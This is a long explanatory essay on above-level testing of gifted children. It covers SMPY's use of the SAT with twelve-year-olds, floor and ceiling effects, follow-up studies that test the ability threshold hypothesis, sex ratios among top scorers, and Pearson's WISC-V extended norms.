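The SAT also required fast work, good reading and calm under pressure. Stanley saw this as an advantage because the accelerated courses he planned for the children required the same things. He accepted that a child who did much better on the Stanford-Binet than on the SAT might need help, but thought such a child was less likely to do well in accelerated courses. The SAT therefore measured readiness for fast courses as well as reasoning, and a brilliant child who worked slowly could do badly on it.

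### The first searches

Stanley and two doctoral students, Lynn Fox and Daniel Keating, held the first talent search at Johns Hopkins in March 1972. It was open to seventh- and eighth-graders from the Baltimore area who were in the top 5% in ability, along with a few ninth-graders who were young for their grade. About 450 took part in the mathematics and science contests. Of these, 223 boys and 173 girls took the mathematics part of the SAT and the easier of the two mathematics achievement tests.

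Among the boys, 49% scored 500 or more on the math part of the SAT. The highest score was 790, from a thirteen-year-old who was already in the ninth grade. A seventh-grader two months past his twelfth birthday scored 740, and 620 on the verbal part. Keating told Nature that the first big surprise was how many of the children could solve kinds of problems they had not seen in class.

The 1976 search shows the spread more clearly because it was limited to children of seventh-grade age. All 873 had scored at the 97th, 98th or 99th percentile on the mathematics part of a grade-level achievement test. George (1979), a member of Stanley's staff, reports in *The Talent-Search Concept* that the boys' SAT mathematics scores ran from 220 to 780 and the girls' from 260 to 610. Two boys at most two percentile points apart on the achievement test could therefore be 560 points apart on the SAT. The boys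 averaged 459 and the girls 422, compared with 402 for a national sample of eleventh- and twelfth-graders.

Verbal scores were similarly spread out. Hansen reports that among pupils at the 99th percentile of their grade-level tests, 6% scored 300 or below on the SAT's verbal part, 39% between 310 and 400, 40% between 410 and 500, and 13% between 510 and 600. About 3% scored higher. The verbal part was harder for them than mathematics, with 45% scoring 400 or below, compared with 23% in mathematics.

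SMPY came to define a mathematically precocious child as one who scored at least 500 in mathematics before the age of thirteen. Stanley estimated that such children were in the top 1% of their age group or better, and that one child in ten thousand reached 700 before thirteen.

### The screen and the floor

In every search, children took the SAT only after scoring high on an ordinary test for their own grade. This screening required little from SMPY because schools already gave such tests. It was necessary because a test hard enough for the best children is too hard for most of the others, whose scores bunch near the minimum (a floor effect) as high scores do near the maximum at a ceiling.

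The SAT's effective floor was well above its lowest reported score of 200. George puts the score from pure guessing at about 270 in mathematics and 230 on the verbal part. The test had 60 mathematics questions with five options each, and each wrong answer lost a quarter of a mark. Two children who guessed at every question would quite often end up 50 points apart by luck. We can therefore learn little from a twelve-year-old's mathematics score of 300 except that the test was too hard.

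SMPY adjusted the screen as it learned how many children scored near the floor. In 1972 it admitted the top 5%, and the SAT was too difficult for a sizable minority. It admitted only the top 2% in 1973 and 1974. In 1974, just five of 1,519 children scored at chance level.

A stricter screen excludes more children who belong in the talent search. Suppose the grade-level test has a reliability of 0.9 and a child's average result over many attempts would be exactly at the 98th percentile. With a cut-off at the 98th percentile, the child has only a 50% chance of getting in. The chance rises to about 71% with a cut-off at the 97th percentile and 90% at the 95th. Partly for this reason, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) lowered its cut-off to the 97th percentile in 1976. The children wrongly excluded are mainly those near the cut-off, since a child far above it would rarely miss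 it.

Some children also screened themselves out. SMPY sent practice materials to all 1,076 children who applied in 1976, and about 19% did not turn up for the test. George thinks most of the absent children had done badly on the practice questions. If so, the published averages are somewhat higher than they would have been had every applicant taken the test.

The SAT's ceiling was also too low for some students. By 1979 two boys, one in seventh grade and one in eighth, had scored 58 and 59 out of 60 in mathematics. These scores were so close to the maximum that the SAT, like the grade-level test it was supposed to replace, could not measure the full extent of their ability.

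### Does the SAT measure the same thing at twelve?

The College Board wrote the SAT's mathematics section for high school juniors and seniors, but meant it to require only mathematics taught up to the ninth grade. Most seventh-graders had not yet studied algebra. Stanley and his student and later colleague, Camilla Benbow, argued that this made the SAT a better test of reasoning for seventh-graders than for older students.

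Suppose a question asks for two consecutive odd numbers that add up to 36. A seventeen-year-old can write x + (x + 2) = 36 and solve it by a practised method. A child who has never seen an equation may notice that the two numbers must average 18, so they must be 17 and 19. Benbow and Stanley described this difference using the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom's ranking of mental tasks by complexity. They thought the older students mostly worked at the level of "application", and the children at the higher level of "analysis".

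A rival explanation is that children score well on the SAT because they have met the material early, from a parent, a book or an advanced class. Some of SMPY's own results fit this explanation. Bates was taking college courses when he took the test, and the highest scorer in 1972 was already a grade or more ahead. The ten boys who did best in that search then took the harder mathematics achievement test, which covers high school coursework. Their scores ranged from 610 to 800, with a median of 690, so they had either learned a good deal of high school mathematics or worked it out during the test. George describes both ability and exposure, writing that a high scorer must have a keen mind that has "picked up a great deal extra" beyond school lessons.

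The two explanations are hard to separate in a child who learned algebra from a library book, since that takes both ability and access to the book. They differ more in what they imply about children with low scores. If exposure matters a lot, the search will miss able children who had no access to mathematics outside their lessons. James Coleman, in another chapter of Benbow and Lubinski's collection, offers some evidence that access matters. He compared high school dropouts with pupils who started with the same scores and stayed in school. Over two years the dropouts gained 44% as much as the others in verbal skills but only 10% as much in mathematics. Few of them picked up mathematics without being taught, although children who enter talent searches may well be different.

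Benbow and the psychologist Leroy Wolins looked for evidence in the individual questions, using the answers that 8,879 seventh-graders and 7,351 high school students gave to the same form of the SAT in January 1981. The seventh-graders had to have scored at or above the 97th percentile on a national achievement test. The high school students had not been screened this way, but most of them planned to go to college. One of the 60 questions was faulty, leaving 59 to analyze.

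| Group | Students | Correct on the average question | Left blank on the average question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh-grade boys | 4,341 | 40% | 12% |
| Seventh-grade girls | 4,538 | 33% | 14% |
| High school boys | 3,694 | 51% | 6% |
| High school girls | 3,657 | 42% | 8% |

These percentages suggest that the test was about the right difficulty for the children. Under the Rasch model, a question that someone has a 40% chance of answering correctly gives information of 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25.

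Benbow and Wolins then asked whether the same questions were hard for both age groups. To make differences between easy questions comparable with differences between hard ones, they converted each percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% became 0 and 90% became 1.28. The difficulties in the two age groups correlated at 0.95, for boys and for girls. If the children had been unable to understand any question about a topic they hadn't been taught, the order of difficulty would have differed much more between the age groups.

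In Benbow and Wolins's study, nine of the 59 questions were easier for the seventh-graders than for the high school students, and these seemed to require abstract reasoning more than advanced knowledge. This is the study's best evidence for Stanley's view, although Benbow and Wolins did not analyse the content of the questions exhaustively.

They concluded that the test was free of item bias, meaning that no particular questions put one group at an unusual disadvantage. Their figures support this better for sex than for age. They split the variation in difficulty into two parts, the first due to the overall gap between two groups and the second due to that gap being larger on some questions than on others. The second part was less than a fifth of the first for boys and girls (0.0044 against 0.0235), but almost equal to it for the two age groups (0.0248 against 0.0279). On a question of medium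 difficulty, the gap between the age groups therefore typically differed from its average by about 8 or 9 percentage points. Two students of different ages with the same total score had thus probably answered somewhat different questions correctly.

This method also cannot detect a disadvantage that affects every question equally. If lack of teaching made all 59 questions harder for the children by the same amount, the order of difficulty would stay the same, and the effect would look like a difference in ability.

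### Same pattern, different units

Lola Minor, a graduate student at Johns Hopkins, worked with Benbow to find out whether those 1981 answers reflected the same underlying abilities at both ages. In their chapter of the collection, they sorted the questions into arithmetic, algebra, geometry and a small miscellaneous group. They divided these into 15 sets of three to five questions, matched for difficulty within each subject. Then they used factor analysis to estimate how many separate abilities were needed to explain the correlations between scores.

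They compared the two age groups under three increasingly strict assumptions:

- The same three abilities (arithmetic, algebra and geometry) explain the scores in both groups.
- In addition, each set of questions is equally strongly related to its ability in both groups, so that the scores have the same units.
- In addition, the measurement error is the same in both groups.

Boys and girls of the same age met all three conditions, but the two age groups met only the first. The average mismatch between the model and the data was 0.012 under that first condition, but rose to more than 0.09 when the model required equal units. Minor and Benbow concluded that the test was "structurally, but not quantitatively, similar" at the two ages, and that scores at twelve should probably not be interpreted like scores at seventeen. A 100-point gap between two children may reflect a larger or smaller difference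 in ability than the same gap between two high school students.

The three abilities were closely related in both groups, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 in high school and 0.84 to 0.92 in the seventh grade. A single ability, presumably mathematical reasoning, could therefore account for most of the scores at either age. The groups differed mainly in the loadings, which measure how strongly each set of questions is related to its ability. The loadings were about equally high in all three subjects in high school but lower in the seventh grade, by an average of about 20% in arithmetic and about 32% in geometry.

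Minor and Benbow took the children's greater reliance on arithmetic as support for Stanley's argument, but the rival explanation predicts the same result, because arithmetic is what seventh-graders have been taught. Question difficulty could also explain much of the difference, since geometry was the hardest subject and arithmetic the easiest. If a third of the older students and a quarter of the children can solve a typical geometry question, the question's information, P(1−P), falls from 0.22 to 0.19, about 16%. An arithmetic question that goes from 60% correct to 50% loses no information. Loadings would then fall further in geometry than in arithmetic even if the test measured the same ability at both ages. The drop in loadings across all subjects could come from the screen, since children who are all in the top 3% differ less in ability, which weakens correlations.

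In 2016, Warne and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving SAT mathematics questions to gifted middle school pupils and to high school students with similar scores on a separate intelligence test. The high school students worked faster and were more familiar with the content. This shows that exposure makes some difference. But intelligence tests usually report standing within an age group, so students with matched scores may still differ in absolute ability, which could account for part of the difference in speed.

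In a second comparison, which used the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, the same questions tended to be hard for younger and older pupils. Warne and colleagues found that most questions work similarly at different ages, but that a local curriculum or a child's own schooling can change how some work. They also point out that there is little research on this. Professional standards require evidence of validity when a tester uses a test with a new population, and talent searches had by then been giving the SAT to children for more than forty years.

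The evidence supports using the SAT to compare twelve-year-olds who have had similar schooling. It gives less support for the claim that a child who scores 600 reasons as well as a seventeen-year-old with the same score, since the child may reason better and know less. None of these studies shows how much of the difference between two twelve-year-olds' scores comes from what each has been taught.

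### Growth and retreat

SMPY ran its own test sessions until 1976. From 1978 the children took the SAT at the regular national sessions, so the searches could grow without SMPY having to provide halls or examiners. In 1979 Stanley persuaded the president of Johns Hopkins to create a separate office for the searches, which later became the Center for Talented Youth. Duke, Northwestern and the University of Denver started regional searches with SMPY's help.

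More than 70,000 young students took the SAT in January 1984. By the mid-1990s, estimates in Benbow and Lubinski's collection ranged from 140,000 to about 200,000 children a year. Stanley wrote that SMPY's work had reached far more than a million children, though that figure may include some who never took the test. The talent searches had also spread to younger children, who took tests such as an admission test for private secondary schools. Duke TIP alone reached 108,000 students in 2013 through its searches for grades four to seven.

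Duke ended its search during the pandemic. Before that, in October 2020, it had announced that it would run no programmes that academic year, and it planned to stop requiring seventh-graders to take the SAT or the ACT, the other main college entrance test, according to Applerouth (2020), a test-preparation company. KD College Prep's *Duke TIP Has Ended* cites a report in *The Chronicle* that the cancelled summer sessions of 2020 had left the programme financially unsustainable.

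Other centres still test above grade level, but the SAT is now one option among several. Northwestern offered such tests to grades two to nine in 2023–24, according to the Center for Talent Development's *CTD Assessment Guide for Families and Educators* (2023). Students without the required scores could submit a portfolio to its programmes instead. The Center for Talented Youth at Johns Hopkins accepts several tests and has two levels of entry, for children working two or four grades ahead, according to TestPrep-Online's *Johns Hopkins Center for Talented Youth (CTY) Programs*.

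Some children now take a practice version of the SAT at home under remote supervision. The Davidson Institute offers this with Northwestern through its *Grade 6-10 Above-Grade Level Testing Partnership* and has scheduled sessions up to April 2027. Western Michigan University's *CTD Assessment Partnership* offered practice tests on four dates in 2025, each with at most 100 places. George had warned that a talent search needs strict control over its test to prevent coaching. Such control is harder if a practice test's questions are already public.

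Staff from three of the universities that run talent searches now want ordinary schools to use above-level testing. *Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools* argues that schools could use the results to challenge pupils all year, whereas most talent-search programmes last only a short time. Nine years earlier, its co-author Shoplik had written that schools made little use of above-level tests.

The SAT has also changed. In 1995 the College Board shifted the scale, which raised SMPY's verbal threshold from 430 to 510 for the same performance. Since 2024 American students have taken the test on a computer, in two stages for each subject. Those who do well in the first stage get harder questions in the second, and the others get easier ones. This should help twelve-year-olds near the floor, who no longer spend the second half of each subject on questions far beyond them.

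Adaptive testing does less for those at the top, because an adaptive test can only draw on the questions in its pool. The Center for Talent Development's *NUMATS Family Guide 2018* (2017) said that adaptive tests for a pupil's own grade lacked questions hard enough for advanced students. Each section of the digital SAT still has a maximum score of 800. Unlike the 1981 test, the digital SAT also allows a calculator throughout the mathematics section, and arithmetic was the subject most closely tied to the younger children's scores in 1981. The findings of Benbow, Wolins and Minor may therefore not hold for children who take the SAT today.

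## Whether scores above the usual ceiling predict anything

Talent searches showed that children with nearly identical scores on a grade-level test could be hundreds of points apart on the SAT. Those gaps are worth measuring only if they are related to what the children go on to do, and many psychologists and educators have doubted that they are. According to the threshold hypothesis, more ability stops helping above some level, often put at an IQ of about 120. Benbow and Lubinski (1993), in *Psychological profiles of the mathematically talented*, cite several writers who thought that being in the top 1% was enough even for exceptional scientific work.

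SMPY, which David Lubinski has directed with Benbow since 1991, has followed its participants for decades. Nearly all of them were far above an IQ of 120 as children, so if ability still makes a difference among them, there can't be a threshold at 120. SMPY's list of *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) includes the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified".

### How a low ceiling can look like a threshold

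Even if more ability always helps, a study that uses too easy a test can miss the effect. Suppose that ability in the whole population follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on the item scale, and that within the top 1% it correlates at 0.4 with some later achievement. A researcher gives 100 people from the top 1% the easy test described earlier, with 40 items of difficulty 0. The test measures these people so imprecisely that their scores would correlate with the achievement at only about 0.15, and if everyone got full marks, no correlation could be calculated. In a group of 100, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant, so about two researchers in three would find no significant link. With 40 items of difficulty 3, the expected correlation is about 0.28, and about four researchers in five would detect it.

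Applicants who all score in the top 700s on SAT mathematics may still differ in ability, and those differences may matter, even if the scores don't help tell the applicants apart. Park (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, a master's thesis supervised by Lubinski and Benbow, notes that engineering and physics professors often say these scores "don't mean much" because all their applicants have them.

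A low ceiling on the outcome has the same effect. If nearly everyone in the top 1% finishes college, a researcher who counts only college degrees will find little difference between the able and the exceptionally able. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, therefore set four conditions for a fair study: a test with a high enough ceiling, a large sample, several outcomes that are rare or have high ceilings, and enough years for people to become experts. They argue that earlier research supporting a threshold did not meet these conditions. This makes the earlier research weak evidence for a threshold, but only studies that meet the conditions can show whether one exists.

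### The top and bottom quarters of the top 1%

Benbow published the first large study of whether scores above the usual ceiling predict anything in 1992. She started with about 2,000 students whom SMPY had placed in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning at about age thirteen, and used surveys from five and ten years later to compare the top quarter of this group with the bottom quarter. An average of 367 men and 100 women in the top quarter answered each survey question, compared with 248 men and 282 women in the bottom quarter.

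Benbow and Lubinski report that the top quarter did significantly better on 34 of 37 measures, and that the pattern held for both sexes. The differences averaged 0.64 standard deviations. The largest by far was 1.24, on later standardized tests. The averages for grades, course choices, career goals, prizes and the other categories ranged from 0.27 to 0.65. These smaller figures are more useful, because it is more surprising that a test predicts what people study or achieve than that it predicts scores on another test.

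Benbow also correlated the early SAT mathematics scores with the College Board achievement tests in mathematics and science that some students took at the end of high school. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 and averaged 0.45 for males and 0.40 for females. With a correlation of 0.45, the early score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the later ones. That is a lot for students with such a narrow range of ability, tested four or five years apart, and random noise could not have produced it.

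The group's IQ range depends on the scale used. Benbow and Lubinski write that the top 1% runs from an IQ of about 135 to over 200, as wide a range as from the bottom 2% to the top 2%. But IQs of 200 come from ratio scores or extrapolation. If ability follows a bell curve, the top quarter of the top 1% has an average deviation IQ of about 147 and the bottom quarter about 136. Benbow's results are more impressive if the gap was only 11 points, but SMPY's participants were not a random sample of the top 1% and may have been more spread out.

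The students in Benbow's study were only about 23 at the last survey, too young for most patents or professorships, but later studies ran longer. Lubinski and Benbow describe more than 2,300 participants, divided into quarters by their combined SAT score at thirteen and followed for over 25 years. The top quarter was much more likely than the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published research or literary work, obtained a patent or reached the top 5% of incomes. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population, in which fewer than 2% of people earn a doctorate and about 1% hold a patent.

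Park studied a similar group of 2,409 people from SMPY's first three cohorts. Between 77% and 82% of each cohort had answered a survey at about age 33, and Park updated the records using university websites, a patent database and Amazon. The table shows people's average SAT scores from before age thirteen, grouped by their later careers. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The groups overlap, since someone with a doctorate may also hold a patent.

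| Later outcome | Mathematics | Verbal |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's or master's degree in STEM, no doctorate | 575 | 450 |
| PhD in STEM | 642 | 499 |
| Tenure-track STEM post, other US university | 659 | 478 |
| Tenure-track STEM post, top-50 US university | 697 | 534 |
| At least one patent | 626 | 471 |
| PhD in the humanities | 553 | 572 |
| Novel or other literary publication | 561 | 567 |

The average mathematics score rises with each level of academic attainment in science. If scores above the 99th percentile made no further difference, the averages in the first four rows should be about the same. The fourth row represents only 18 people, but the lowest mathematics score among them was 580, higher than the scores of more than 60% of all participants. Two participants in the whole study had already reached 800, the ceiling of even the above-level test.

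The table also shows that the balance between the two scores matters. People who obtained patents and people who published literary work had similar combined scores, but they differed by 1.67 standard deviations in how far their mathematics scores exceeded their verbal scores. A low ceiling would hide this difference, as DeVoss had recognised in Terman's study.

A smaller SMPY study added spatial reasoning to the two abilities measured by the SAT. In the late 1970s, 563 participants took spatial tests meant for high school seniors. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Lubinski and Benbow report that their two SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in which kind of work they had produced and the spatial score for another 7.5%, leaving more than four-fifths unexplained.

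### One child in ten thousand

SMPY's third cohort had 320 members, who had all scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 on the verbal part before age 13, placing them in about the top 1 in 10,000. *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001), a ten-year follow-up, reported that in their early twenties they were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the rate expected in the general population. *Who Rises to the Top* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed the same group to age 38, by which time 44% had earned a doctorate.

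A single cohort could have been unusual, especially one that SMPY had found and helped. Duke TIP also had records of equally high scorers from the 1980s and 1990s, and *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, by Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016), compared 259 of them with SMPY's cohort. The researchers used web searches to find out what the Duke participants had achieved by age 40.

| Outcome | Duke, 259 people | SMPY, 320 people |
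|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 37% | 44% |
| Doctorate from a top-ten university | 16.3% | 22.5% |
| Tenure at a college or university | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 39% | 24% |
| At least one patent | 9% | 15% |
| At least one book | 2% | 3% |

Chance could explain most of the differences between the groups. The gap in doctorates is 1.7 times its standard error, and the gaps in tenure are about the same multiple of theirs. The gap in patents is slightly over twice its standard error. The gap in publications is almost four times its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference between the groups or in how the researchers counted. The two groups are otherwise similar enough to show that SMPY's results were not peculiar to the children it found.

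The Duke sample was independent of SMPY's, but all five authors had ties to SMPY or Duke TIP. Matthew Makel and Martha Putallaz worked at Duke TIP. Lubinski and Benbow ran SMPY, and Harrison Kell had been a postdoctoral fellow with them, according to Vanderbilt University (2014). Duke and Vanderbilt both had an interest in showing that talent searches work.

Comparisons with the general population make these results look stronger than they are. A doctorate rate of 37% is roughly twenty times the normal rate, but children in the top 1% would also have easily beaten it. A better comparison is with other gifted children. Medical Xpress (2016), which carried Duke's announcement, reports that the Duke group also did better than people in the top 1%. Lubinski and Benbow make the same claim for both groups. Neither comparison shows whether a child at 1 in 100,000 goes on to do more than a child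 at 1 in 10,000.

Lists of famous alumni are even weaker evidence. Nature names the mathematicians Terence Tao and Lenhard Ng, Mark Zuckerberg, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Lady Gaga among those who passed through the Johns Hopkins centre. Searches like these have tested millions of children, and even a random selection of them would include some who later became famous.

SMPY's newest follow-ups focus more on how participants' lives turned out than on whether their scores predict success. Lubinski's publication list (2026) includes a 2023 paper on exceptional men and women at fifty and a 2025 paper on what participants think of their schooling. Two more are in preparation, one on how participants contribute to their communities and one on how parenthood affects their incomes. In *Study Updates* (2026), Benbow and Lubinski told participants from the 1970s that their next survey would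 begin in January 2027, about 15 years after the last one. Most of them will then be in their sixties, late enough to compare whole careers.

### Ability or opportunity

None of these studies used random assignment, and SMPY was set up to find high scorers and get them into faster courses. In the 2001 follow-up, 95% of the participants had used some form of acceleration, such as skipping a grade or taking college courses early. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that enough of this kind of education improves the chances of an outstanding career. If they are right, some of the relation between scores and careers comes from the help that followed a high score.

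Small early advantages can also grow. Benbow and Lubinski cite the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's research on Nobel laureates, 55% of whom came from ten universities. A student who gets into one of these universities meets better teachers and more useful colleagues. Two children who were almost equally able at twelve could therefore end up with very different careers.

SMPY's researchers have tried to answer this objection by comparing people with the same level of education. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 people from the top 1% for more than 25 years. They grouped them by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate) and found that, within each group, people with higher SAT mathematics scores before age thirteen were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.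 Lubinski and Benbow add that the results are similar when researchers account for the quality of the university.

This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that high scorers achieve more only because they get more degrees. It doesn't rule out earlier help, or encouragement not reflected in their degrees. But according to Nature, both SMPY and the Johns Hopkins centre were at first open to anyone in the top 1%. The bottom quarter of that group could get much of the same help as the top quarter, so eligibility alone is unlikely to explain the gap between them. A stronger test would compare children who just reached a programme's required score with those who just missed it. The two groups would be almost equally able, but only one would have had the programme's help.

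Another problem is that tests help decide some of the outcomes. Universities use test scores to choose students, so people who are good at tests are more likely to get a doctorate whatever the tests measure. Patents and novels are better evidence because nobody needs a test score to obtain a patent or publish a novel. The relation between scores and patents is also harder to explain by confidence or family connections alone, because people with strong verbal scores presumably had these advantages too but tended to succeed in other fields. Still, a child who does well in mathematics will usually get more encouragement in it, which would strengthen the same pattern.

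The numbers are often small. The 4.3% of Duke participants with tenure at a research-intensive university were 11 people, so a few errors in a web search could change the figure noticeably. Some people are also hard to find online, particularly if they have changed their names. About a fifth of SMPY's participants did not answer the survey at age 33, and if the less successful were less likely to reply, the published rates are too high. Income is harder to record accurately than a degree. A 2015 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog questioned an income figure in SMPY's 2014 midlife follow-up, and the sociologist David Weakliem suspected the researchers had calculated it from broad categories.

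These objections cast more doubt on the size and causes of the relation than on whether it exists. It appears across several cohorts and many outcomes, including some that admissions offices don't control. The evidence is good enough to reject a threshold at an IQ of 120 or at the 99th percentile, at least for academic and scientific careers. But the relation is much too weak to predict what a particular child will do. Of the 320 children in SMPY's top cohort, 85% had no patent by the age of 38 and more than half had no doctorate.

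### Thirteen boys to one girl

The far tail of a distribution is useful for finding exceptional people but poor for comparing groups. In 1983 Benbow and Stanley reported that about two boys for every girl had scored 500 or above on SAT mathematics by the age of thirteen. The ratio was about four to one at 600 or above and thirteen to one at 700 or above. Ten years later, in a paper that also looked for biological causes of the difference, Benbow and Lubinski wrote that these ratios had "remained relatively stable over the past 20 years".

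The 13 to 1 ratio of boys to girls at the top later fell sharply. Researchers at Duke analysed 30 years of results from 1.6 million seventh-graders in the top 5%. Pacific Standard's *Smartest Girls Find Gender Gap in Math, Science* reports that boys still outnumbered girls by more than 3 to 1 among those scoring 700 or above. Such a large change within a generation cannot be genetic. Girls may have taken more mathematics or entered the searches in greater numbers, and the test itself changed. The remaining gap could have social causes, biological ones or both, and we can't tell which from the ratio alone.

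The instability arises partly because a bell curve thins out so quickly. Suppose boys average 0.2 standard deviations above girls and their scores are slightly more spread out, with standard deviations of 1.05 and 0.95. Among children above the overall average, there would be 1.17 boys for every girl. Beyond 3.72 standard deviations above it, the level that one person in 10,000 reaches on a standard bell curve, there would be almost 10. Now suppose the difference in averages falls to 0.1 and the standard deviations become 1.03 and 0.97. The ratio above the average falls only from 1.17 to 1.08, a change teachers would hardly notice in an ordinary classroom, but the ratio in the far tail falls from almost 10 to 3.6.

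Counts in the tail are also small, particularly for the less common group. If a search finds 130 boys and 10 girls, the ratio is 13 to 1. But a count of 10 could easily arise by chance if the expected number were anywhere from about 5 to 18, so the underlying ratio might be as low as 7 to 1 or as high as 27 to 1. The children also entered the talent search by their own choice or their parents'. If families or teachers were less likely to put forward a mathematically able girl than an equally able boy, the ratio would be higher among entrants than among all children.

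A ratio of test scores also does not give the ratio of people who can do the work. A bibliography at the University of Oregon summarises a study by Wainer and Steinberg, which found that women generally scored lower than men on SAT mathematics even though they did about equally well in a first-year college mathematics course. Those students were mostly far below the level of the talent-search children, so the result may not hold in the far tail. If it does, a cut-off at 700 would exclude some girls who would have done as well as the boys it admits.

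## Extended norms for the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests

The SAT could separate SMPY's participants because most of them got many of its questions wrong. A child tested individually by a psychologist usually takes a Wechsler or Stanford-Binet scale instead, and these have too few hard questions for the brightest children. The psychologist can then give a harder test, or score the same answers with extended norms, a table that goes up to higher scores.

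Pearson publishes extended norms for the WISC-V, the 2014 edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, which covers ages six to sixteen. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) raised the highest subtest score from 19 to 28 and the highest composite score from 155 or 160 to 210, without adding any questions to the test. The National Association for Gifted Children had asked for a way to identify children who score far above 130.

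### How the same answers earn a higher score

To score the WISC-V, the psychologist first converts the raw score on each subtest into a scaled score, using the table for the child's four-month age band. Scaled scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so the ordinary maximum of 19 is three standard deviations above average. The psychologist then adds the scaled scores from certain subtests and converts the sum into a composite on the usual IQ scale. Full-scale IQ uses seven subtests, while a narrower composite such as Verbal Comprehension uses only two.

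Under the ordinary norms, several raw scores at the top of a subtest convert to the same scaled score of 19. Similarities, in which the child says how two things are alike, has a maximum raw score of 46, but a child who has just turned nine needs only 37 for a 19. Raiford and colleagues give the example of a nine-year-old, Child A, who scored 46. The extended table raises Child A's scaled score from 19 to 26. Child A also gains one point on Vocabulary and none on the other five subtests, so the full-scale IQ rises from 146 to 154. Verbal Comprehension, which consists only of Similarities and Vocabulary, rises from 155 to 180.

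Similarities has nine marks above the 37 needed for a 19, but other subtests have far fewer. Matrix Reasoning, in which the child chooses the missing piece of a pattern, has 32 questions. The table below shows the scores for children aged 8 years to 8 years 3 months. The third column gives the rarity of each extended score on a bell curve, and the last gives the Fluid Reasoning composite for a child who scores 19 on the composite's other subtest.

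| Correct answers | Extended score | One child in | Fluid Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 19 | 740 | 155 |
| 27 | 21 | 8,100 | 162 |
| 28 | 23 | 136,000 | 168 |
| 29 | 25 | 3.5 million | 174 |
| 30 | 27 | 137 million | 180 |
| 31 or 32 | 28 | 1 billion | 183 |

From 26 to 30 correct answers, each additional correct answer adds two points to the subtest score, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the 30th is a lucky guess, the rarity of the child's score goes from one in 3.5 million to one in 137 million. Full-scale IQ rises by only one or two points, because six other subtests count towards it.

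The norm group is far too small to supply these figures directly. It had 2,200 children, or about 67 in each four-month band if their ages were evenly spread. A group of 67 has only about a 9% chance of including a child at least three standard deviations above average. The ordinary maximum score of 19 must therefore depend partly on results from other ages and on the assumed shape of the curve, and a score of 27 must depend on them almost entirely.

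Pearson's tables don't reflect this growing uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval, the range likely to contain the true score, is 152 to 163 for a full-scale IQ of 160 and an equally narrow 200 to 211 for an IQ of 210. The formula for regression to the mean gives both intervals if the reliability is about 0.96 at every level. The expected true scores are then 157.6 and 205.6, with a margin of 5.8 points either way. But the error is largest for children who answer almost everything correctly, as a child scoring near 210 has done.

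The extension also raises the maximum scores less for older children, as Raiford and colleagues acknowledge. An eight-year-old with perfect scores on the seven main subtests would have a full-scale IQ of 207, while a child just under seventeen would get 180. In Verbal Comprehension, the older child would get 158, only three points above the ordinary maximum.

### The 108 gifted children

Pearson took five years to publish the extended norms because it needed results from very able children, whom psychologists could find only by using the published test. Psychologists from NAGC eventually supplied 108 usable cases. The children's average age was 9.6 years, and 71% were boys.

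| Composite | Ordinary mean | Extended mean | Ordinary maximum | Extended maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale IQ | 134.9 | 136.3 | 156 | 162 |
| Verbal Comprehension | 140.7 | 143.5 | 155 | 180 |
| Fluid Reasoning | 128.6 | 129.7 | 155 | 171 |
| Processing Speed | 112.7 | 112.9 | 144 | 148 |

About 43% of the children had higher full-scale IQs on the extended norms, by an average of about 3 points. Even in a group that psychologists had picked out as highly gifted, most children's full-scale scores were the same on the standard and extended tables.

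Raiford and colleagues conclude that the extended norms improved differentiation among highly gifted children. The scores did spread out more, but they were bound to, since the new table can only raise a high score or leave it unchanged. The norms were also based partly on this sample, so it could not provide an independent check on them. NAGC's experts confirmed that the scores matched their expectations, but those expectations probably came partly from earlier IQ tests. A better check would compare children who all scored 19 on the ordinary norms, to see whether those with higher extended scores did better on another, harder test. SMPY's follow-ups provide this kind of evidence for the SAT.

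Nobody in the sample had a full-scale IQ above 162, yet the full-scale table continues 48 points higher. Nobody scored 27 or 28 on any subtest either. The norm group of 2,200 ordinary children can't supply the missing data, since only 16 of them had any composite of 150 or more. That is close to the expected number, because the WISC-V has fourteen composites and the bell curve predicts about one child at 150 or above on each.

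Pearson extended the norms for the previous edition, the WISC-IV, in 2008, with the same maximum scores of 28 and 210. A parent quoted Pearson's report in a thread that another parent, bronxmom (2009), started on a forum for gifted families. According to the quoted passage, none of the 2,200 children in the norm group reached a full-scale IQ of 150, and only one reached 151 on a related composite.

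In the same discussion, one mother said that the psychologist had stopped asking her son questions once he reached a score of 19, because there seemed to be no point in going on. Extended norms could not give him credit for questions he was never asked. Another parent reported that the extended norms had turned a tiny gap between two of her children's scores into a fairly large one, and bronxmom asked whether the gap showed in real life.

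### How rare is a score of 210?

The table shows how rare each deviation IQ is on a bell curve and how many children to expect at that level in the United States, assuming about 45 million aged six to sixteen.

| IQ at or above | One child in | Expected in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 31,600 | 1,400 |
| 170 | 650,000 | 69 |
| 180 | 21 million | 2 |
| 190 | 1 billion | 0.04 |
| 200 | 76 billion | 0.0006 |
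| 210 | 9 trillion | 0.000005 |

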